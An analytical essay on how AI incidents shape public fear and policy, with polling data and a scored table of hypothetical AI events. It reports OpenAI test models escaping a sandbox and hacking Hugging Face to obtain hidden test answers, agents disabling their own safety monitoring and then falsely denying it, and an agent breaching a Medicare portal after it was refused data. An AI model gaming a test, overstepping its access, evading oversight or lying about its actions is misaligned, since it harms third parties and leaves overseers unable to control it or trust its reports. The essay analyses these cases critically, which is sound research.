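Household bills may not fully explain opposition to data centres. In Emerson's summer poll, 79% of people with postgraduate degrees opposed them, compared with 37% of those whose education ended with high school. Higher bills hurt poorer households most, and people with less education tend to earn less, so if cost were the only concern, we would expect less educated people to be more opposed. Highly educated voters may also dislike AI companies, worry about the climate or fear for their own office jobs.

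Supporters of data centres do better with concrete arguments too. In the Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument*, people compared nine arguments for building data centres, two at a time. The argument about blue-collar jobs won 65% of its pairings, while the one about the AI arms race won 40% and the one about the risk of China storing Americans' data won 39%. Voters therefore seem to give little weight to distant dangers, even when those dangers are reasons to build more AI.

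The ballot measures on data centres are not a fair test of whether household bills matter more to people than extinction. Voters may be able to stop a data centre from being built a mile from home, but no town can vote on whether a company trains a dangerous model. Some who voted against data centres may have been thinking about extinction and taken their only opportunity to oppose AI. Others would probably have voted against a warehouse or a quarry too.

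### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how much one injury can matter when a regulator already has the power to act. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

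Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. The state called the vehicles unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. Officials said the company had not at first shown them video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Within days Cruise stopped all its driverless cars in the United States. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

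Cars kill about 40,000 people in the United States each year, and very few of those deaths change anything. This crash had more signal value because almost any human driver would have checked where the woman was before moving. The dispute over the video then widened the question from one car to whether regulators could trust the company. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept operating in the same city, so officials had concluded that Cruise was dangerous rather than turned against driverless cars in general.

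California restricted Waymo in November 2026 even though the company reported no collisions or injuries. The state barred its driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction area and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

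Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that month. The ban could therefore lead to more deaths if passengers travel with human drivers instead. But it may still have been rational, because Waymo produced the figure itself, and an average over every kind of road is weak evidence of how a car will behave around an unexpected closure at high speed.

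Officials made the decision in both cases, with no sign that a frightened public had forced them to. They could act within days or weeks because the companies needed a permit that the state could revoke. Companies need no comparable federal permit to train an advanced AI model, so an equally alarming incident in a laboratory would not lead to such a quick response.

### Do local harms lead to national action?

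Extinction has meanwhile become a common worry, shared by 73% in Quinnipiac's September poll. Agreement that the danger deserves attention predates that poll. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cites earlier research in which 59% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among the 26% who disagreed, the most common objection, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more.

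Many people also support policies aimed at loss of control. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86% of 1,007 likely voters, and 83% of the Republicans among them, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and an off switch is easy to support when the question mentions no drawbacks. Even so, a politician who proposed one would not first have to convince people that AI could be dangerous.

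Concrete harms have led to more rules, but most of those rules deal only with the harm that prompted them. A town that rejects a data centre does not make AI models safer, and the company may build in the next county. A chatbot that reminds a child to take a break could run on a model that nobody has tested for dangerous abilities. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns about everyday harms could achieve no more than age limits, parental controls and symbolic bans. They hope that campaigners can use the same anger to win independent audits, safety testing and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks.

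Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually became a single cause. Love Canal is an even closer precedent, because a local campaign there led to a national programme. But its residents needed federal money, whereas voters who can stop a data centre at a local election have less reason to seek federal help. National legislation can also weaken local rules. In May 2026, 44 attorneys general opposed a federal bill on children's online safety because it would override many state laws, including those on chatbots, according to the California Attorney General's *Don't Call It Kids' Safety if Kids Aren't Safe* (2026).

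Laws on catastrophic risk can pass without a visible victim. In September 2025, two weeks before it passed the chatbot law, California began requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. No disaster or wave of public fear preceded this requirement. Legislators and safety groups had worked on the issue for more than a year, and Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. Still, this was a state law, and much narrower than a mobilization.

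Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted that voters would demand action as AI's harms accumulated. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) found that AI still ranked only 30th of 40 issues in importance to voters, though it was rising faster than any other. By autumn, candidates of both parties were campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale.

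Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the newsletter Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. This is only weak evidence that voters did not care about AI, because when all candidates promise to protect jobs and children, voters have little reason to choose between parties on the issue. Transformer also noted that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while those favouring safety did well. It considered strong national legislation much more likely than before the election, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

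## What did the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 do to public fear?

The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to a test of whether an AI incident can frighten the public. Safety researchers had warned of something like it for years, the news was widely reported, and several pollsters were already asking Americans about AI. Polls that asked the same question before and after the incident show little sign that it made people more worried. Officials were more alarmed, but they had been worried since Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April.

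### How the news came out

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released, could exploit known weaknesses in software. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, explained that the company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacks to see everything the models could do. OpenAI meant to keep the models in an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to get the hidden answers to the test.

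Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and described "tens of thousands of automated actions". On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible and called the episode "unprecedented". OpenAI's announcement turned news of a cyberattack into a story about AI escaping from its makers. Lange (2026) reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters article about a September poll, that neither company had known about the hack at first.

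The story was still in the news seven weeks later. On 10 September, CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) quoted an expert as saying that what happens inside the leading AI companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them". That month a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned, fearing that AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that within the next decade at more than 10%.

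OpenAI also kept disclosing other cases of its agents misbehaving. By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Many of the cases were older than the news about Hugging Face, but someone who followed the announcements could have mistaken them for a run of new failures. Separately, the Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

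Two of the later cases had more signal value than their harm would suggest. On 20 October OpenAI said that agents had recently treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. In saying so, OpenAI admitted that it did not fully understand its own technology.

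### A familiar story without pictures

People could follow the story without knowing anything about computer security. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press article from 23 July, opened by comparing the event to science fiction. If Tversky and Kahneman were right about imagined stories, decades of science fiction films should have made the event easier to believe.

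People can also dismiss a danger more easily when they know it from fiction. Peter Wallich, the former AI Security Institute adviser, told Kahn and Forlini that people had often dismissed the idea of a model acting against its user's wishes as science fiction. The hack was evidence that this could happen, but it still sounded like the plot of a film.

Editors had no pictures of the event, and nothing like the live footage of 11 September 2001. ABC News used a December 2023 photograph of a phone displaying OpenAI's logo, and Scientific American showed a similar phone in front of blurred computer code.

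The hack also had no victim the public could easily pity or identify with. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. It was still checking whether the break-in had affected customer or partner data. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI was lucky the hack had hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

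Hugging Face also reacted unusually for a victim. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for wider access to models without restrictions, whereas grieving parents had asked the Senate for protection from AI after the deaths linked to chatbots. The company had tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because studying an attack looks much like preparing one. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

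The hack would probably score high on the psychometric scales for being new, involuntary and hard to control, but low for being fatal or catastrophic.

### Had the models gone "rogue"?

Experts disagreed about the word that many headlines used, and Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it. He told Stokel-Walker that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", and had found a way to cheat. He thought the hacking methods were not wholly new, though he was struck by how the agent combined several weaknesses and carried on into a live system. He called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get that far.

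Hobbhahn replied that "rogue" is accurate if it means behaviour far from what OpenAI intended, and doesn't imply that the model had developed malicious goals. OpenAI had set the task, but hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to complete it.

Woodward and Hobbhahn mostly agree about what happened, and neither thinks the model was malicious. They disagree about whether a system that ignores an obvious limit while pursuing an assigned goal has gone rogue. The answer affects what people conclude about future events. If the models simply cheated on a badly secured test, OpenAI can build a better test environment. If capable models tend to ignore limits that a human employee would take for granted, the same thing could happen wherever a company gives them a long task.

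Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told ABC News that people should treat the hack as a warning shot "to not make [AI models] smarter", which would probably require countries to cooperate. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, thought the test itself was "totally normal" but that models had become powerful enough for such tests to reach real systems. He expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point.

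John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was more sceptical. He pointed out that people have launched cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the same abilities help models both attack and defend. He also noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful.

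A company can have a commercial reason to publicise a real event. The disclosure also made OpenAI look careless. Jake Williams, a security researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that he suspected a failure of the company's controls and asked why any business would trust it with sensitive data again. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought OpenAI had neither isolated nor monitored the test well. If most of the public saw the hack this way, it may have made them angry with OpenAI without making them more afraid of AI.

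### Did concern rise?

Surveys taken after the hack can show its effect only if the same pollster asked the same question before it. Without that earlier result, a high level of concern in a September poll could predate the hack.

YouGov's polls come closest to a proper before-and-after comparison. In the poll from 29 May to 1 June, 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 63% thought so in the poll of 1,559 people from 25 to 27 July, four to six days after OpenAI's statement. The shares who thought the pace was about right (22%, then 24%) or too slow (1%, then 2%) also barely changed. Quinnipiac likewise found little change between March and September in views on whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life.

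Lange reports that the share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. Both polls came after the hack, so the rise cannot show what happened to opinion in July. The table compares these results with two annual surveys.

| Survey and answer | Earlier result | Later result | Main news in between |
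|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 65% (29 May–1 June) | 63% (25–27 July) | The Hugging Face hack |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August) | 39% (17–20 September) | Warnings by Anthropic researchers |
| Bentley University and Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (2026) | A year of AI news |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 50% (2025) | 52% (22–28 June 2026) | A year of AI news, before the hack |

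Both changes measured within 2026 could be due to chance. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between the two polls is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The true change could then have been anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7.

The same calculation for the two YouGov polls, each with a margin of error of 3.3 points, puts the change between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. This rules out a large jump in the belief that AI is moving too fast. By comparison, worry about terrorism rose by 34 points after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

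Asking people whether AI is advancing too quickly is a poor way to measure fear. Someone who already thought so in June could have been terrified by the hack and still given the same answer in July. The question can only detect changes of opinion, so it misses any increase in how strongly people felt.

Shifts in opinion also differed by party. Between the two YouGov polls, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66% to 56% among Republicans and from 71% to 68% among Democrats, but rose from 59% to 65% among independents. Margins of error are larger for these smaller groups, so some of the movement is probably due to chance. Still, it would be surprising if a frightening event had made Republicans less concerned.

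A better test would be for YouGov to repeat a question from its earlier poll with the same wording. It asked whether people agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, a claim adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author. Before the hack, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. In the same poll, 43% thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, and 17% thought it was better. People who think AI reasons badly may have found it hard to believe that it could outwit its developers, or may have blamed the developers when it did.

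### What else was happening?

Even a clear rise in public fear between June and September would not show that the hack caused it. The September warnings are the most obvious alternative explanation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its results as a response to "a series of warnings" that week.

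The hack and the warnings may also have reinforced each other. A woman who ignored the hack in July might have remembered it in September, when she heard that a researcher had resigned, and only then become worried. She might have dismissed the researcher as an eccentric if the hack hadn't happened, and forgotten the hack if the researcher hadn't resigned. In that case no poll could divide her worry between the two events, because both were necessary.

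Fear of losing work was rising too. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 62% to 75%. People with these worries might well say that AI harms society, whatever they thought of the hack. The surveys are also annual, so they cannot show how much of the change came before July.

The campaign for the midterm elections on 3 November gave candidates reasons to talk about AI's everyday harms, which probably raised concern about AI. The United States was also fighting a war in Iran, which probably drew people's attention away from AI. These two effects could have masked each other.

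A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could remind half of a sample about the hack, tell the other half about an ordinary cyberattack, and compare their answers. The Engagious focus groups in August are the nearest equivalent, but they had no comparison group. Even a good experiment would only show how the story affects people who hear it, so it couldn't measure the effect on the whole country, where many people missed the story.

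### What did officials do?

Much of the American government's activity on AI safety came before OpenAI's statement. President Trump's June order invited companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Later that week, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos. Kahn and Forlini report that the controls forced Anthropic to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. The controls ended two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help develop a scale for grading how serious such failures are.

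Officials had also asked OpenAI to hold back the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hack. The company made it widely available on 9 July, after talks about its safeguards. But the hack happened during a test in which OpenAI had deliberately loosened the safeguards, and checking what the public can do with a model doesn't prevent an accident inside the company. Wallich called most existing AI regulation "fundamentally limited" because it does not cover how developers use models internally.

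Before OpenAI's statement, Bloomberg had also reported that the White House was considering a proposal for an industry body to set standards for advanced AI. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar body, with membership voluntary at first and compulsory once the safety tests had proved reliable.

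Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the hack "extremely alarming" and asked for compulsory independent testing, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, both called for federal action on AI. But Lange wrote on 22 September that little had come of such calls, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

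That was nine weeks after OpenAI's statement. Congress passed its main security laws within ten weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but nobody died in the hack, so the government's own behaviour in June is a fairer standard. It imposed export controls then over a way around Fable's safeguards, yet it took no public measure of similar force over an actual break-in in the nine weeks after OpenAI's statement. Officials may have put pressure on OpenAI privately, as they had over the release of Sol.

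Some people in the administration already distrusted warnings from AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to get rules that would burden smaller competitors. An official who believed this could easily treat OpenAI's disclosure as fearmongering too.

### Do warning shots work?

People who still expect warning shots to change policy can argue that their effects add up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the hack might not lead to regulation by itself, but it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American policymakers. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the development of superintelligence at Control AI, said people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit".

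Their argument depends on the audience being prepared. Officials who had spent months worrying about Mythos could see at once why a model that hacked another company mattered. This fits Kingdon's view that a single event has most effect when it confirms an existing worry. Most voters were not prepared, and a near miss can reassure people who don't already know what nearly happened. If so, campaigners have to do much of the persuading before an incident.

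The focus groups support part of this argument, because the hack made an impression on ordinary people once somebody had explained it. But they also suggest that preparation need not take long. At least during the discussion, a short script made catastrophic risks seem more plausible to participants who had not spent years reading about AI safety.

Another explanation for a weak public response is that people no longer get their news from the same few places. A hack that dominates one person's news feed may never appear in another's, which may be why most of the focus group participants had not heard of it. This explanation fits less well with the 69% of Americans who then said they had followed the calls for a slowdown. Some of them were probably exaggerating, as people often do when polled about following the news, but AI stories could evidently still reach a large audience. Prominent people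 backed the September warnings, which also involved a resignation and a dispute between companies and the government. All of these are easier to report than a breach of internal datasets.

A shared audience doesn't guarantee a response either. *The Day After* had an enormous one in 1983 and hardly changed views on nuclear policy.

People also fear different things about AI, including lost jobs, harm to children, surveillance and extinction. An incident that confirms one fear may mean little to people worried about another. In a discussion of polling by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI more salient. The same discussion noted that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Changes people see at work may therefore influence them more than news of a hack.

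Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggested that separate fears need not weaken each other, and people with different worries can support the same policy. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, 55% thought a slowdown would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad.

People who agree that AI should be safer can still disagree about what government should do, and the experts who commented on the hack wanted very different things. Casar wanted compulsory testing, and Soares wanted developers to stop making models smarter. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted the government to support American open models, so that companies under attack would not have to depend on Chinese ones. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford instead expected governments to restrict open models, and thought they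 would then have to help defend the organisations that could no longer use those models to protect themselves. Congress could not have adopted all of these proposals, though a frightened voter could have supported any one of them.

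## Which AI events would frighten the public most?

The Hugging Face hack was new and hard to control, but it killed nobody and left nothing to photograph. Other AI events would combine these qualities differently. Scoring a few of them gives a rough idea of which would frighten people most and how much the answer depends on untested assumptions.

### Eight events, six scores

Imagine that each of these events happens next year:

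- Outbreak: someone uses an AI model to help engineer a virus, which spreads through several cities.
- Power or hospital failure: an AI system that helps run a power grid or a hospital makes an error, and dozens of people die.
- Autonomous weapon: a drone that picks its own targets kills a crowd of civilians in a foreign war.
- Children's deaths: several children kill themselves after long conversations with a chatbot.
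- Stolen records: an AI agent breaks into a database, though nobody told it to, and copies millions of people's personal records.
- Self-copying agent: an AI agent copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control, and engineers shut it down before it harms anyone.
- Mass job loss: companies replace several million office workers with AI within a few months.
- Weakened encryption: an AI model finds a way to break some of the codes that protect messages and payments, but nobody seems to have used it yet.

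Each event gets six scores from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most frightening. Catastrophic potential (the apparent chance of many deaths at once), lack of control and involuntary exposure stand for dread. Novelty stands for the "unknown" factor, and ease of picturing and personal closeness stand for vividness. The scores are the author's illustration and do not come from a survey.

| Event | Catastrophic potential | Lack of control | Involuntary exposure | Novelty | Ease of picturing | Personal closeness | Average |
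|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6.17 |
| Power or hospital failure | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.83 |
| Autonomous weapon | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 5.33 |
| Mass job loss | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.00 |
| Self-copying agent | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4.50 |
| Children's deaths | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4.33 |
| Weakened encryption | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.17 |
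| Stolen records | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 |

Many of these numbers are debatable. Children's deaths get 3 for involuntary exposure because children choose to open the app, but a parent who knew nothing about it might say 7. The autonomous weapon gets 2 for closeness because its victims live abroad. The self-copying agent hurt nobody but gets 4 for catastrophic potential because people may wonder what the next one will do.

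The average score for the children's deaths depends on how the six qualities are weighted. If all six count equally, the average is 26 ÷ 6, or 4.33. But in the Basel ratings, a single dimension close to dread mattered far more than any other. Counting the three dread scores twice gives (2 × 8 + 18) ÷ 9, or 3.78. Someone who thinks vividness matters more could instead count picturing and closeness twice, which gives (13 + 2 × 13) ÷ 8, or 4.88.

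The next table ranks all eight events under these weights. The last column leaves out novelty because the Basel data gave little support to a separate "unknown" factor.

| Event | Equal weights | Dread doubled | Vividness doubled | Novelty left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power or hospital failure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomous weapon | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mass job loss | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
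| Self-copying agent | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6= |
| Children's deaths | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Weakened encryption | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6= |
| Stolen records | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6= |

The outbreak and the power or hospital failure take the top two places in every column, and the same four events fill the top half of each. No choice of weights could put the failure above the outbreak, because the outbreak scores at least as high on every scale.

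The order of the bottom four events means very little. Under equal weights, each event's average is 0.17 from the next, and changing one score by one point moves an average by the same amount. Children's deaths can rank anywhere from fifth to eighth.

Equal weights also rank an agent that harmed nobody above the deaths of several children, which is hard to believe. Actual deaths linked to chatbots brought grieving parents to the Senate, while the Hugging Face hack hardly moved the polls. Vividness may deserve more weight than dread here, or averaging the scores may be wrong if novelty can't make up for the lack of a victim.

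### A survey to replace the guesses

Researchers could replace these scores with real ones fairly cheaply by writing a short news report about each event and showing the reports to a representative sample. Some people would rate the events on the six scales, and others would say how frightened they felt. Hussain and colleagues separated their groups this way, which prevents people from adjusting one answer to fit another.

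Each event would need two reports, one in which AI caused the harm and one in which a person or ordinary software did. The difference in fear between them would show how much AI adds. Suppose 2,400 people each read two reports and rate their fear after each one. Eight events make 16 reports, so each report gets 300 ratings. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.8, the margin of error for the difference between an event's two reports is 1.96 × 1.8 × √(2/300), or about 0.3 points, which is precise enough to detect any politically important effect.

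However, eight events are too few to estimate six weights. The researchers would have to add dozens more or vary the details of each event, such as how many people died and how far away it happened. They should also ask people to name the country's biggest problems before mentioning AI, and contact them again a week later to see whether the fear has lasted.

People are not very good at predicting how they would react to something that hasn't happened. But a survey like this would also provide a baseline. If one of the events later happened, pollsters could repeat the same questions, which they could not do properly after the Hugging Face hack.

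### The Medicare breach

Two real events from 2026 resemble the ones at the bottom of the table. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine failed to get non-public data from one Australian government agency, then hacked into a website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents the government gave to parliament.

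The agent copied public and non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or login details. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but did not tell Australia until 10 September. It then emailed an inbox meant for public tip-offs. Nobody noticed the message until the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

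Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about the breach on 24 September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). A journalist immediately asked how many of Australia's 27 million people it had affected, and Albanese replied that there was no evidence that it had affected any individual. Another asked whether the AI had started this itself or whether a foreign state was behind it. The reporters wanted to know who the victims were and who was to blame, but the answers offered little to make the story frightening.

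Albanese nevertheless called the breach unacceptable, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set up a taskforce. OpenAI apologised and announced its own Australian taskforce to help prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

On 10 November the Australian government said it would create an AI safety regulator that could fine companies. All developers of the most advanced models would have to meet its standards to operate there, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press article. They would have to report incidents quickly, including cases where a model behaves in ways they didn't intend.

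The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One was to consider a new criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Yet Albanese called the breach "minor in terms of direct implications", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. He was responding to the breach's signal value rather than its harm, because he was worried about what a similar failure could do elsewhere.

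The public has shown much less sign of alarm. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026), published in mid-November, reports that the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that 65% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The share was 52% in 2024 and 64% in March, so nearly all of the rise came before the public heard of the breach. Xinhua gives no interview dates, so some people may have answered before Albanese's announcement.

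Australians are wary of AI agents. The market research firm Conjointly surveyed 1,442 adults in October, and *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 51% would not consider using a personal agent, while 26% would. Half would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking first. Only 25% would let one add items to a shopping list, the most popular task. Without an earlier survey for comparison, we can't tell whether the breach contributed to this wariness, and people may just not want software to spend their money.

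The Australian government may have acted so firmly because it already wanted tighter regulation. It had been calling for this before the breach and was preparing AI laws for 2027, according to *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which an event helps advance a proposal that already exists. The United States had no comparable bill ready when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack.

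The breach also gave Australians someone to be angry with. A foreign company had entered at least four government websites, taken months to disclose it and then written to the wrong address. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Reuters, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thought the government had decided that Australians' concern about such risks favoured action, even if the United States objected. On this view, politicians were relying on worry that had built up over years and did not need new fear to act.

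### The weaknesses in encryption

Encryption protects data such as bank payments and private messages by scrambling it with mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used online. Both discoveries came from tests of models that the companies had not yet released.

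These flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies did not name the affected methods or explain how an attack would work. They said the public faced no immediate threat, and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum cryptography standards, which can also resist attacks by quantum computers. But both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

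Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending*, an Axios article, that the National Security Agency called on Wednesday for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, with the backing of eight large technology companies. The same day, the agency and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on the newer standards. Independent cryptographers called the attack impractical, and it has nothing to do with the weaknesses in the joint statement.

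By Saturday officials were trying to calm people down. One told Axios that nobody's bank account was being drained and that people did not need to hoard food. The story had lacked images like these. Such denials may reassure people who had already imagined the worst, but they may also give others the idea.

The clearest reaction came from investors. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, whose value depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. These price changes are poor evidence of public fear, because investors sell when they expect others to sell, and most people own little or no cryptocurrency. The news is too recent for a poll to have measured its effect on public opinion.

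A few visible victims could quickly raise this event's score, even if the mathematics stayed the same. If thieves used a similar weakness to empty thousands of bank accounts, ease of picturing might rise from 1 to 6 and personal closeness from 4 to 7. The event's average would then rise from 4.17 to 5.50, enough for third place under equal weights.

The Medicare breach was even less frightening than the stolen records in the table, because the agent took nobody's personal information. Lowering the closeness score from 5 to 2 to reflect this reduces the average from 4.00 to 3.50. The low scores fit the apparent lack of public panic over both events, but this is a weak test of the ranking, because the author knew about both events when choosing the scores and no event from the top of the table has happened for comparison. The scores are also a poor guide to what officials do. Governments responded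 quickly to both events, with new regulation in one case and urgent security upgrades in the other.

### What could mute a frightening event?

The scores assume that everyone knows AI caused the harm, but in practice people may never agree that it did. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts an event as AI harm only if there is a direct link between what the system did and the harm, and that link is often hard to establish.

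After an outbreak, investigators might need months to work out that somebody had engineered the virus. If a chatbot had helped, its developer could then argue that the instructions it gave were already in textbooks. A dispute about the chatbot's contribution could last as long as the one over the origin of Covid-19. A power cut often has several causes, and the operator and the software supplier each have a reason to blame the other. After a drone strike, an army could say that an officer had approved the target.

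Such disputes could change the ranking. Scores start at 1, so the outbreak's average of 6.17 is 5.17 points above the minimum, while the self-copying agent's is 3.50 points above it. As a rough calculation, if people attribute 90% of what the agent did to AI, the agent produces 0.9 × 3.50, or 3.15, points of fear of AI. The outbreak produces more than that only if people attribute at least 61% of it to AI (3.15 ÷ 5.17). If they attribute less, the public could be terrified of the outbreak and still fear AI less than it would after an escape that hurt nobody.

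Harm spread over time or across many people is less frightening for a different reason. Hoffmann points out that databases of AI incidents cannot easily capture harms that never occur as separate events, such as AI companions weakening human relationships or students learning less because they rely on AI. Journalists also have difficulty covering these harms because there is no particular day on which to report them.

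Mass job loss is fourth in the table only because it happens within months. If employers instead stopped replacing people who left, the same number of jobs could disappear over ten years with nothing to film, though the total harm to workers might be just as large. Lowering the scores for novelty from 4 to 2 and ease of picturing from 6 to 3 would reduce the average from 5.00 to 4.17 and move mass job loss down to joint sixth.

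People may also blame a human user. In what Hoffmann calls AI misuse, the user intends the harm and the developer doesn't. In 2023, for example, members of the online forum 4chan used voice software from the company ElevenLabs to make celebrities appear to say hateful and violent things. People would naturally blame those who typed the words. Similarly, the public could remember an engineered outbreak as an act of terrorism and give little thought to the AI model's role.

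Blaming a user would not necessarily protect AI's reputation. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, misuse was the bigger concern for most Americans. For them, a terrorist's use of a chatbot would confirm that the chatbot was dangerous.

A company might even prefer people to blame the AI. After the Medicare breach, the Independent Australia opinion article *AI hype masks corporate failures and undermines workers* argued that hype about AI conceals corporate failures and deflects accountability. Calling an AI "rogue" can have this effect, because it makes a badly supervised product sound as if it escaped control. But it also makes the technology more frightening, which few companies want.

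### Frightening events and informative ones

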